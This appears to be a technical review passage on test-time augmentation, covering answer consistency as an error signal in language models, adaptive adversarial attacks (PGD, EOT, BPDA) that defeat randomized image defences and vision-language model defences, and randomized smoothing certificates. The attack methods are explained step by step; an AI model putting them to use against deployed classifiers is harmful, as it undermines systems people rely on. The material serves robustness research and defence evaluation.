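In a broader and more recent comparison, repeating the question worked better than paraphrasing it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 16 models on six benchmarks, including arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. Agreement across paraphrases had a lower AUROC on all six, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.76 for agreement among repeated answers to the original question. They suggest that paraphrases sometimes change the question's meaning, which would justify different answers. The two studies also measure disagreement differently, which may partly explain their conflicting results.

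Wu and colleagues' own method puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to a palace. A program then compares 30 answers given with such sentences to 30 given without them. The method reached an average AUROC of 0.80, but generating 60 answers per question is a lot of computation for a warning. It reached only 0.60 on high-school statistics, partly because the models gave the same wrong answers with and without the added sentence.

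### Why copies agree on a wrong answer

A model can give the same wrong answer across copies because it has learned a bias that mild perturbations don't affect. In Kalita and Singh's tests on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, a pretrained ResNet-18 was right on only 62.9% of the scans, yet its answer stayed the same on 91.3% of the perturbed copies. One of the six perturbations, a two-degree rotation, left these small images unchanged, so all the changed answers came from the other five, on about 10% of their copies. Even if every change had occurred on a scan the model got wrong, its answers on those scans would still have stayed the same for about 72% of the copies made with those five perturbations.

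Part of the cause was an imbalance in the training data. Healthy scans made up 47.2% of it and scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, only 8.0%, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The network recognized just 12% of the drusen scans. A standard correction adds the logarithm of each class's share of the test set divided by its share of the training set to that class's logit:

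$$z'_c=z_c+\log\frac{\pi_c^{\text{test}}}{\pi_c^{\text{train}}}$$

This correction raises the logit for drusen by 1.14 and lowers the one for healthy scans by 0.64. It increased the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53%, on average across the convolutional networks tested. It closed about 40% of the difference between accuracy and consistency, so the imbalance was only part of the problem. The correction requires knowing the class shares in the new data, and it worked less well when a program had to estimate them without labels.

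Kalita and Singh then created the same problem on purpose. They removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from a CIFAR-10 training set, and the resulting classifier recognized only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set. Its answers for those pictures still stayed the same under 82% of the perturbations.

In language models, a similar bias can come from false statements in the training text. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions while varying the prompt, for example by reordering the options. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, most errors persisted across the variations. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, many more answers changed, which suggests the models were guessing. But on one Med-HALT question, about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline,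 which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options.

Disagreement between answers can give much less warning of errors in one model than in another with the same accuracy. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, but changing the prompt altered Llama 2's answers to 60.5% of the questions and Llama 3's to only 31.0%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that more self-consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

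Ganesh and colleagues also tested four scores on three benchmarks to see whether they detect false answers. One such score was the entropy of the model's output. In 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, the scores differed significantly between answers that persisted across prompts and answers that changed. They differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such scores detect consistency instead of correctness. That is somewhat too strong given the six positive results, but it fits the TruthfulQA results well.

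Correcting persistent errors calls for information from outside the model. When Ganesh and colleagues gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, many more answers became consistently right. Some persistent errors became inconsistent answers, because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different passages. Those answers were still unreliable, but comparing the answers across paraphrases could now reveal the problem.

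## Does it stop adversarial images?

Test-time augmentation can undo many attacks designed for an undefended model, but it gives far less protection against an attacker who knows about it. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several defences based on random changes to the image. Most looked strong at first but failed, partly or completely, against attacks designed to defeat them.

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute the gradient of its loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the correct answer less likely. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping each pixel within a limit ε of its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A typical limit is 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

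An adversarial attack adds a faint pattern fitted to the exact position of every pixel. Cropping, mirroring or resizing the image shifts the pattern away from the positions it was calculated for, which can cancel much of its effect. A cat's ears are still recognizable after the same change, so the model may return to the right answer.

### Aiming at the average

A two-pixel image can show both the defence and the way around it. Suppose a classifier computes a score by tripling the left pixel's brightness and subtracting the right pixel's, then labels the image "cat" if the score is above 95. Both pixels have brightness 50, and the attacker may change each by up to 4. The defender averages the scores of the image and its mirror image.

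| Left and right pixel | Score as submitted | Score when mirrored | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 (no attack) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 46, 54 (attack on the image as submitted) | 84 | 116 | 100 |
| 46, 46 (attack on the average) | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one lowers the submitted image's score the most. Mirroring swaps the pixels, so the same change raises the mirrored image's score, and the average is back at 100. An attacker who knows about the mirroring can work out that each pixel has an average weight of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and darken both. This lowers the score by only half as much, but in both orientations, so the answer is wrong whichever orientation the program uses.

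Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this idea to attack randomized defences. It is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a single change δ that raises the expected loss over all the defender's random perturbations t:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

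Here f is the classifier, L the loss, y the correct class and T the distribution from which the defender draws perturbations. The attacker has to know T but not which perturbations the defender will draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it at each step by drawing n perturbations and averaging their gradients:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta\, L\big(f(t_i(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

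Randomness protects a model mainly by making each of these gradients unreliable, and averaging them removes that protection. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss with an average slope of 0.1, but the slope varies between perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the slopes are normally distributed, a single perturbation gives the attacker the right direction only 58% of the time. The average over 25 perturbations has a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives the right direction 84% of the time. With 100 perturbations, this rises to 98%.

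As with other errors, voting lowers accuracy once the model is wrong on most copies. If an attack fools the model on 60% of random copies, a prediction from one copy is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 25 independently drawn copies is right only about 15% of the time.

### The first random defences

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of the simplest random defences. It enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then adds black borders of random widths to bring it to 331. The defence draws one of 12,528 possible combinations of size and position and runs the classifier once, so it uses test-time augmentation's random perturbations without combining predictions over several copies.

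Random resizing and padding was very effective against attackers who didn't know about it. A strong iterative attack reduced the Inception-v3 classifier's accuracy to 0% on images it had classified correctly before the attack. With random resizing and padding, accuracy on the same attacked images was 96.9%. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.7 percentage points. An entry that combined it with a model trained on attacked images came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition.

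Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the resizing and padding but targeted a fixed selection of patterns. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. EOT doesn't need all of them, because a fresh random sample at each step is enough to estimate the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

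In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo and colleagues tested five changes to the image: cropping and rescaling it, reducing the number of colour levels, applying JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean images. The best kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tested.

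Some of these changes have no useful gradient. Rounding a pixel value, for example, gives the same result for many nearby inputs, so a tiny change to the pixel usually has no effect at all. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real transformation g when it computes the model's answer, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. Since g(x) looks much like x, the simplest substitute is to pretend that g does nothing:

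$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The approximation is good enough to guide the attack over many small steps. BPDA and EOT together reduced the accuracy of the strongest of the five defences to 0%.

These failures were part of a wider pattern. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid or distorted the gradient without removing the model's weakness. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

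### How to test a defence

Athalye and colleagues conclude that a defence needs to face an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They also list results that should make a tester suspicious:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access;
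- random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses;
- a much larger limit on the attack hardly increases its success;
- an attack with no limit at all still sometimes fails.

Each of these suggests that the search is missing damaging changes that exist. For instance, an attack with no limit on how much it changes the image could replace a cat with a picture of a fox, so it should always succeed. Xie and colleagues' results already showed a similar sign. Against Inception-v3 with random resizing and padding, the mildest one-step attack left 65.1% accuracy, while the much stronger iterative attack left 96.9%. Their explanation, that iterative attacks fit too closely to the original network, is plausible, but it also means that the attacks had not been optimized against the defended network.

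A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat passing the checklist as sufficient proof of robustness, although it doesn't cover every way a defence can hide gradients.

### A barrage of random transforms

Raff and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt in 2019 with the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). It applies several randomly chosen transformations to each copy of the image, with random strengths and in random order, and a vote over the copies decides the answer. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and noise removal among the transformations. Raff and colleagues reported that, under attack, BaRT was 24 times as accurate as adversarial training.

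Unlike many earlier evaluations, the original evaluation of BaRT included an attack that took account of the defence by combining EOT with BPDA. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that this attack was still too weak. They rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

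The original attack was weak because BPDA used poor substitutes for the gradient. It trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Each output pixel of that network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network couldn't imitate a crop, which can move part of a picture much further. This attack left BaRT with 52.3% accuracy. Treating every transformation as if it did nothing worked better, leaving 36.5%. Using the exact gradient wherever one existed, and the imitation networks only where it didn't, left 25.2%.

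Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They used only transformations with usable gradients, so that weak substitutes for gradients couldn't make the defence look better than it was, and automatically tuned how often and how strongly to apply each one. The defence averaged the class probabilities over the copies, which worked better than a vote. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under ordinary EOT and 85.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but 6.3% under their improved attack.

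The improvement came mostly from making the gradient less variable. Ordinary EOT computes the loss separately for each copy and then averages the losses. Their attack averages the logits first and then maximizes the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one:

$$\max_{j\ne y}\bar z_j-\bar z_y,\qquad \bar z=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z\big(t_i(x+\delta)\big)$$

where z is the vector of logits. They also reduced the influence of some layers on the gradient and used momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps so that one misleading sample matters less. All of these changes were necessary. With the new form of momentum alone, accuracy fell only to 23%, and with the other two changes but no momentum it fell to 51%. The attack also needed patience, because accuracy kept falling for more than a thousand steps.

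The next table compares these defences before and after the stronger attacks. The two rows for tuned transformations compare ordinary EOT, which already accounts for the defence, with the improved attack.

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under stronger adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformation | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
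| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 29.9% |

The fall from 70.8% to 6.3% came entirely from a better search, so a test can greatly overestimate a defence's strength even when the attacker knows everything about it.

The results on CIFAR-10 are better, since even the improved attack left 29.9% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary model. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) also describes BaRT as one of the few defences to keep some robustness against tailored attacks, citing 29% on CIFAR-10. Random transformations may therefore give some real protection on this dataset, but the tuned defence was less accurate on clean images, scoring 81.1% compared with 95.1% for an ordinary model.

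### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines copies differently, by stacking noisy versions of an image at several resolutions into one input. A network trained on such stacks makes predictions from several of its layers, and a robust aggregation rule merges them. Because it needs this special training, the defence goes beyond ordinary test-time augmentation. Attacks on the defended network tended to add recognizable features of the attacker's target class, which seemed to show that an attacker had to change what the picture depicted.

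Jie Zhang and colleagues soon tested the defence with adaptive attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that its randomness and method of combining predictions hid gradients useful to an attacker. With each pixel change limited to 8/255, their attacks reduced robust accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both. Small, meaningless changes can therefore still fool a model even when other attacks on it produce recognizable changes.

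### Defences for CLIP and other vision-language models

Despite this history, several defences from 2026 rely on changing the input at test time. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses strong noise to decide which images need a defence. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines 64 views of each image in a method called RITA. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question instead of the image.

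The figures from Malik and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues are averages over the same eight image collections, with attacks limited to 4/255 in the first paper and 1/255 in the second. The PDA figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, with attacks limited to 2/255. VQA-v2 contains questions about photographs, and ImageNet-D contains generated pictures to classify.

| Defence | Undefended model under attack | With defence, same attack | With defence, attack that knew about it |
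|---|---|---|---|
| Noise check and counterattack | 0.0% | 69.6% | No clear test |
| RITA | 1.8% | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| PDA, VQA-v2 | 45% | 75% | 70% |
| PDA, ImageNet-D | 25% | 57% | 53% |

### Strong noise as a test for attack

Malik and colleagues measure how far CLIP's embedding of an image moves when a program adds random noise η to the pixels. They call this distance drift:

$$\tau(x)=\lVert F(x)-F(x+\eta)\rVert_2$$

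where F is CLIP's image encoder. With weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones. An earlier defence, test-time counterattack, had used this unusual stability to identify them. With stronger noise the order reverses, and attacked images drift much further. Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack pushes the embedding into a small, isolated region. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise knocks it out and back towards the embeddings of clean images.

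Strong noise alone is also a defence. Adding noise of up to 48/255, twelve times the attacker's limit, to every image raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%. But it lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to about 65%. The program can avoid much of this loss by first testing each image with noise of up to 24/255 and intervening only if the drift is above 0.85.

The intervention can also be a counterattack, as in the best-known variant tested. A counterattack makes a small change to the image that pushes its embedding away from its position after the attack. Replacing that method's weak-noise test with the strong-noise one raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 70%. The new test left about 90% of clean images unchanged. In the same experiments, combining predictions over augmented views gave 55.1% accuracy under attack and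 74.4% on clean images, so ordinary test-time augmentation already provided much of the protection.

Malik and colleagues built the attacks in these main tests against plain CLIP, without accounting for the defence, arguing that real attackers often have only the public model. Results were only slightly worse with a version of PGD that uses EOT, but they don't say that it targeted the drift test. An attacker who knew the threshold could search for a change that fools CLIP while keeping the drift below 0.85. The program would treat that image as clean and pass it to the undefended model. Until someone tries this, the 69.6% in the table shows only how well the defence works against an attacker who is unaware of it.

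### Combining 64 views of an image

RITA compares all the views of an image with several descriptions of each class using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance between a view and a description depends on how much their embeddings differ, and RITA picks the class with the smallest total. It also adjusts the descriptions for each test image and stores views with confident predictions to compare with later ones.

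Most of its protection comes from the views themselves. With the same version of CLIP, Zhu and colleagues report these averages over eight datasets:

| Method | Clean images | Attack limit 1/255 | Attack limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| MTA | 61.9% | 40.9% | 31.0% |
| Averaging over views | 61.1% | 51.6% | 33.8% |
| RITA | 62.0% | 52.7% | 35.0% |

Plain averaging comes within about one point of RITA's accuracy under attack. It also does better than MTA, which looks for where the views' embeddings are densest, possibly because views still affected by the attack lie close together and so get more weight from MTA.

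Zhu and colleagues created the attacks in this table on the original CLIP, without the defence. They also report an adaptive attack that was "aware of augmentation strategies" but barely describe it. It left RITA with 53.4% accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary attack did. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, since they can ignore the information. The result suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, much as AutoAttack was against random transformations. It doesn't show that RITA would withstand a well-tuned version of EOT.

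### Changing the question instead of the image

PDA stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation. A language model rewords the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions, such as whether a picture contains a bowl and what colour it is. The vision-language model answers all 15, the language model combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the resulting five picks the final answer. The attacked image stays the same, so the defence depends on the attack being less effective for questions it wasn't designed for.

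Self-consistency, which repeats the original question, raised accuracy under attack on VQA-v2 from 45% to only 49%, compared with 75% for PDA. Randomly changing the image raised accuracy to 70%, and combining this with PDA raised it to 80%. These comparisons used ordinary PGD, so they don't show how well the image changes would work against an attacker who expected them.

PDA has the clearest adaptive test of the three defences. Xu and colleagues used EOT to search for an image change that works on average over the reworded questions, over the ways of splitting them, or over both. The most damaging attack lowered accuracy from 75% to 70% on VQA-v2 and from 57% to 53% on ImageNet-D. The defence kept most of its advantage, and this test is better evidence than an attack on the undefended model alone.

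Two details still suggest that the attacks could be stronger. The search over both sources of variety matches the real defence most closely, so it should lower accuracy the most, but accuracy on VQA-v2 was 74% under that search and 70% under the search over splits alone. Also, when Xu and colleagues raised the limit for ordinary PGD from 2/255 to 8/255, the undefended model's accuracy fell only from 45% to 39%. Athalye and colleagues listed such a small effect from a larger limit as a warning sign.

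PDA also helps when there is no attack. It raised LLaVA's accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images from 62.5% to 75.8%, so part of its gain under attack probably comes from asking clearer questions. The same may be true of its results with commercial models. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5 ImageNet-D images altered to fool LLaVA, PDA raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 76%. The attacker had no access to GPT-5's weights and did not account for PDA.

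## When does averaging over noise give a guarantee?

A defence that withstands one attack may fail against a better one, as happened with the tuned random transformations. Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies mentioned earlier, provides a proof instead of relying on a search for attacks. It uses the size of the majority to calculate how much anyone could change the image without changing the result.

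Lécuyer and colleagues proposed the method in 2019 with a looser guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee possible for Gaussian noise. Let f be an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give once noise is added:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

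Each pixel value gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is half the full range of brightness.

### The theorem

Suppose f gives the most likely class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every change to the image that is smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

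R is the certified radius. The size of a change is its Euclidean (ℓ2) length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with probability p below it, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 0.84 for p = 0.8.

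With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. If there are only two classes, p_B is 0.2 and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.42.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst classifier that fits what we know. Moving an image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know is that f answers "cat" on a share p_A of the original cloud. The move makes points further along the direction of δ more likely relative to before, so "fox" regions do the most damage if they all lie at that far end. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. After the move, it answers "cat" with probability

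$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, in the worst case a change of size 0.3 leaves "cat" with 60% of the vote, and a change of size 0.5 leaves it with 44%. Any other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which could be a neural network of any size. It is also tight, meaning that p_A and p_B alone can't justify a larger radius, because f could be the worst classifier. The earlier limit on the slope of an averaged score, about 0.4/σ, gives a weaker guarantee. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, it gives a radius of 0.63, while the theorem gives 1.55.

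### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

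The second sample has to be new because the class may have been the most common prediction in the first one partly by chance. Step 4 treats all the other classes as a single class, which keeps the guarantee valid but can make the radius smaller than necessary.

More copies give a larger radius even when the share of votes is the same. With σ = 0.5, 80,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.796 and a radius of 0.41, while 80 votes out of 100 give a bound of only about 0.65 and a radius of about 0.2.

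The lower bound on p_A is highest when all n copies agree. It is then α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. The table uses α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5.

| Unanimous copies | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.464 | None (abstain) |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A radius of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a brightness step in a single pixel value. An ordinary digital image can't change by less than one whole step, so the guarantee from ten unanimous noisy copies has no practical use, even though averaging over them is almost the same operation as randomized smoothing. The theorem doesn't apply to copies made with crops and flips instead of Gaussian noise.

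For a given number of noisy copies, each σ also has a maximum radius that can be certified for any image. Cohen and colleagues report 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but the maximum for that σ with 100,000 copies is 1.91. The listed σ is probably an error, because a later paper gives the same result with the clean accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report for σ = 1.0.

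On ImageNet, predicting from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, while certifying an image took 110 seconds. The program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker could make a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The program would then often abstain, but it would rarely give a wrong answer.

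### Why the base classifier has to handle noise

A large radius requires the base classifier to be right on nearly all the noisy copies, and the noise is heavy. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified with it. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones.

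*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids retraining by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an already trained classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier f. The denoiser only needs to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than removing the attacker's changes.

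Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser gave 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. (Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least the stated size.) A denoiser trained with access to the classifier raised this to 33%, and one trained on other classifiers raised it to 31%. The method therefore also works for online services that don't reveal their models, and Salman and colleagues used it on four commercial ones. The denoisers worked better when they were trained to preserve the classifier's original answer as well as restore the picture.

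Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model and trained nothing. A diffusion model expects an image scaled by √a, with noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step of the process. The program therefore chooses the step at which

$$\frac{1-a}{a}=\sigma^2$$

It multiplies the noisy image by √a, denoises it once and passes the result to a standard classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best.

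Denoising in a single step worked better than the usual many small steps. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process adds sharp details that were not in the original and can turn one object into another. The fresh noise added at each step seems to cause this. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, a multi-step method without fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

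### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Later methods mostly try to reduce the damage that noise and denoising do to the classifier's answers. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the denoiser's mistakes. If the true noise is σε and the denoiser estimates it as σε̂, the denoised image is

$$x+\sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)$$

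so the same error in the estimate does more harm when σ is larger. They search for noise that the denoiser handles badly enough to confuse the classifier, then train the classifier on the resulting pictures. Compared with training on ordinary denoised pictures, this raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at radius 0.5 and from 49% to 56% at radius 1.5.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) remove the separate denoiser. They train one network to represent a picture the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then train it to classify pictures. DensePure (2022) instead denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote over the results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still lists DensePure as the best method on ImageNet.

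The certified accuracies in the table come from each method's own paper or a later comparison. Most rows use the best σ for each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| DensePure (2022) | – | 67.0% | – | 42.2% |
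| One network for denoising and classifying (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Training on the denoiser's worst errors (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row has the highest recent figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The row's results at radii 1.0 and 2.0 are therefore indistinguishable from DensePure's.

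DensePure's figures may also depend heavily on its settings. When Lei and colleagues reran it with a smaller classifier and five votes per noisy copy, certified accuracy fell below the published results, to 38.4% at radius 1.0 and 18.4% at radius 2.0. Their rerun of the diffusion denoiser also fell below its published results, but by less. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

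*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2.0. The second figure uses σ = 0.5. With that σ and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure cannot certify a radius of 2.0, so the paper's certificates may not be directly comparable with the others.

### Accuracy lost to the noise

A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Carlini and colleagues show this trade-off with a classifier that scores 88.6% on ImageNet without smoothing.

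| Noise σ | No change (radius 0) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

A defender has to choose σ before seeing the attack, so no single system has the best figure in every column. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let σ vary from image to image, but an attacker might then change the image in a way that changes σ. They prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is the same for every image within the certified radius. To ensure this, they use a second smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii.

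With σ chosen from 0.5 and 1.0, the new method's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same tests, the diffusion denoiser did better at the first two radii with σ fixed at 0.5 (64.4% and 52.4%) and at the third with σ fixed at 1.0 (24.0%). The new method avoids the worst result of either fixed setting, but uses about 60% more computation.

### The cost of a certificate

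Lei and colleagues timed how long it takes to certify an ImageNet picture on one fast graphics processor. The diffusion denoiser with 10,000 copies took 3 minutes 52 seconds, and DensePure with five votes took more than 52 minutes. A version of Lei and colleagues' own model took 6 seconds, but it was less accurate than the deeper version in the table above.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification by treating the network as nearly linear around each image and calculating the effect of the noise instead of estimating it from samples. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than usual, and up to 494 times faster on small devices. How much this weakens the guarantee presumably depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

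The guarantee is also only probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand could be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with an absolute guarantee, argues that this rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. It also argues that a stricter confidence level would need far more copies, but for a unanimous vote, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same radius. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the same change shrinks the radius from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level.

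### Which changes does it cover?

The certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes made by adaptive attacks, but the radius is small compared with everyday changes to an image. Brightening every pixel value of an ImageNet picture by two steps out of 255 is a change of size 3.04, which is outside every radius in these tables. Smoothing therefore offers no guarantee against most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, even if the vote classifies many of those images correctly.

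The attacks in the previous section limited the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the change. An attack that changes every pixel value by up to 4/255 can have a length of 6.1 on an ImageNet picture. Certifying against it would require a σ of about 1.6, which is larger than the range of brightness, even if 100,000 copies all received the same prediction. A limit of 1/255 corresponds to a length of 1.5, which can be certified for some images.

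*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same mismatch. It smooths a language-model classifier by adding noise to numerical features of network traffic. Accuracy under attack was up to 30 points higher than certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to a cautious bound from only 200 copies. But the attacks limited the change to each feature, while the certificate limited the total length of the change. The attacks were also built against a different model, so the gap may partly reflect weak attacks.

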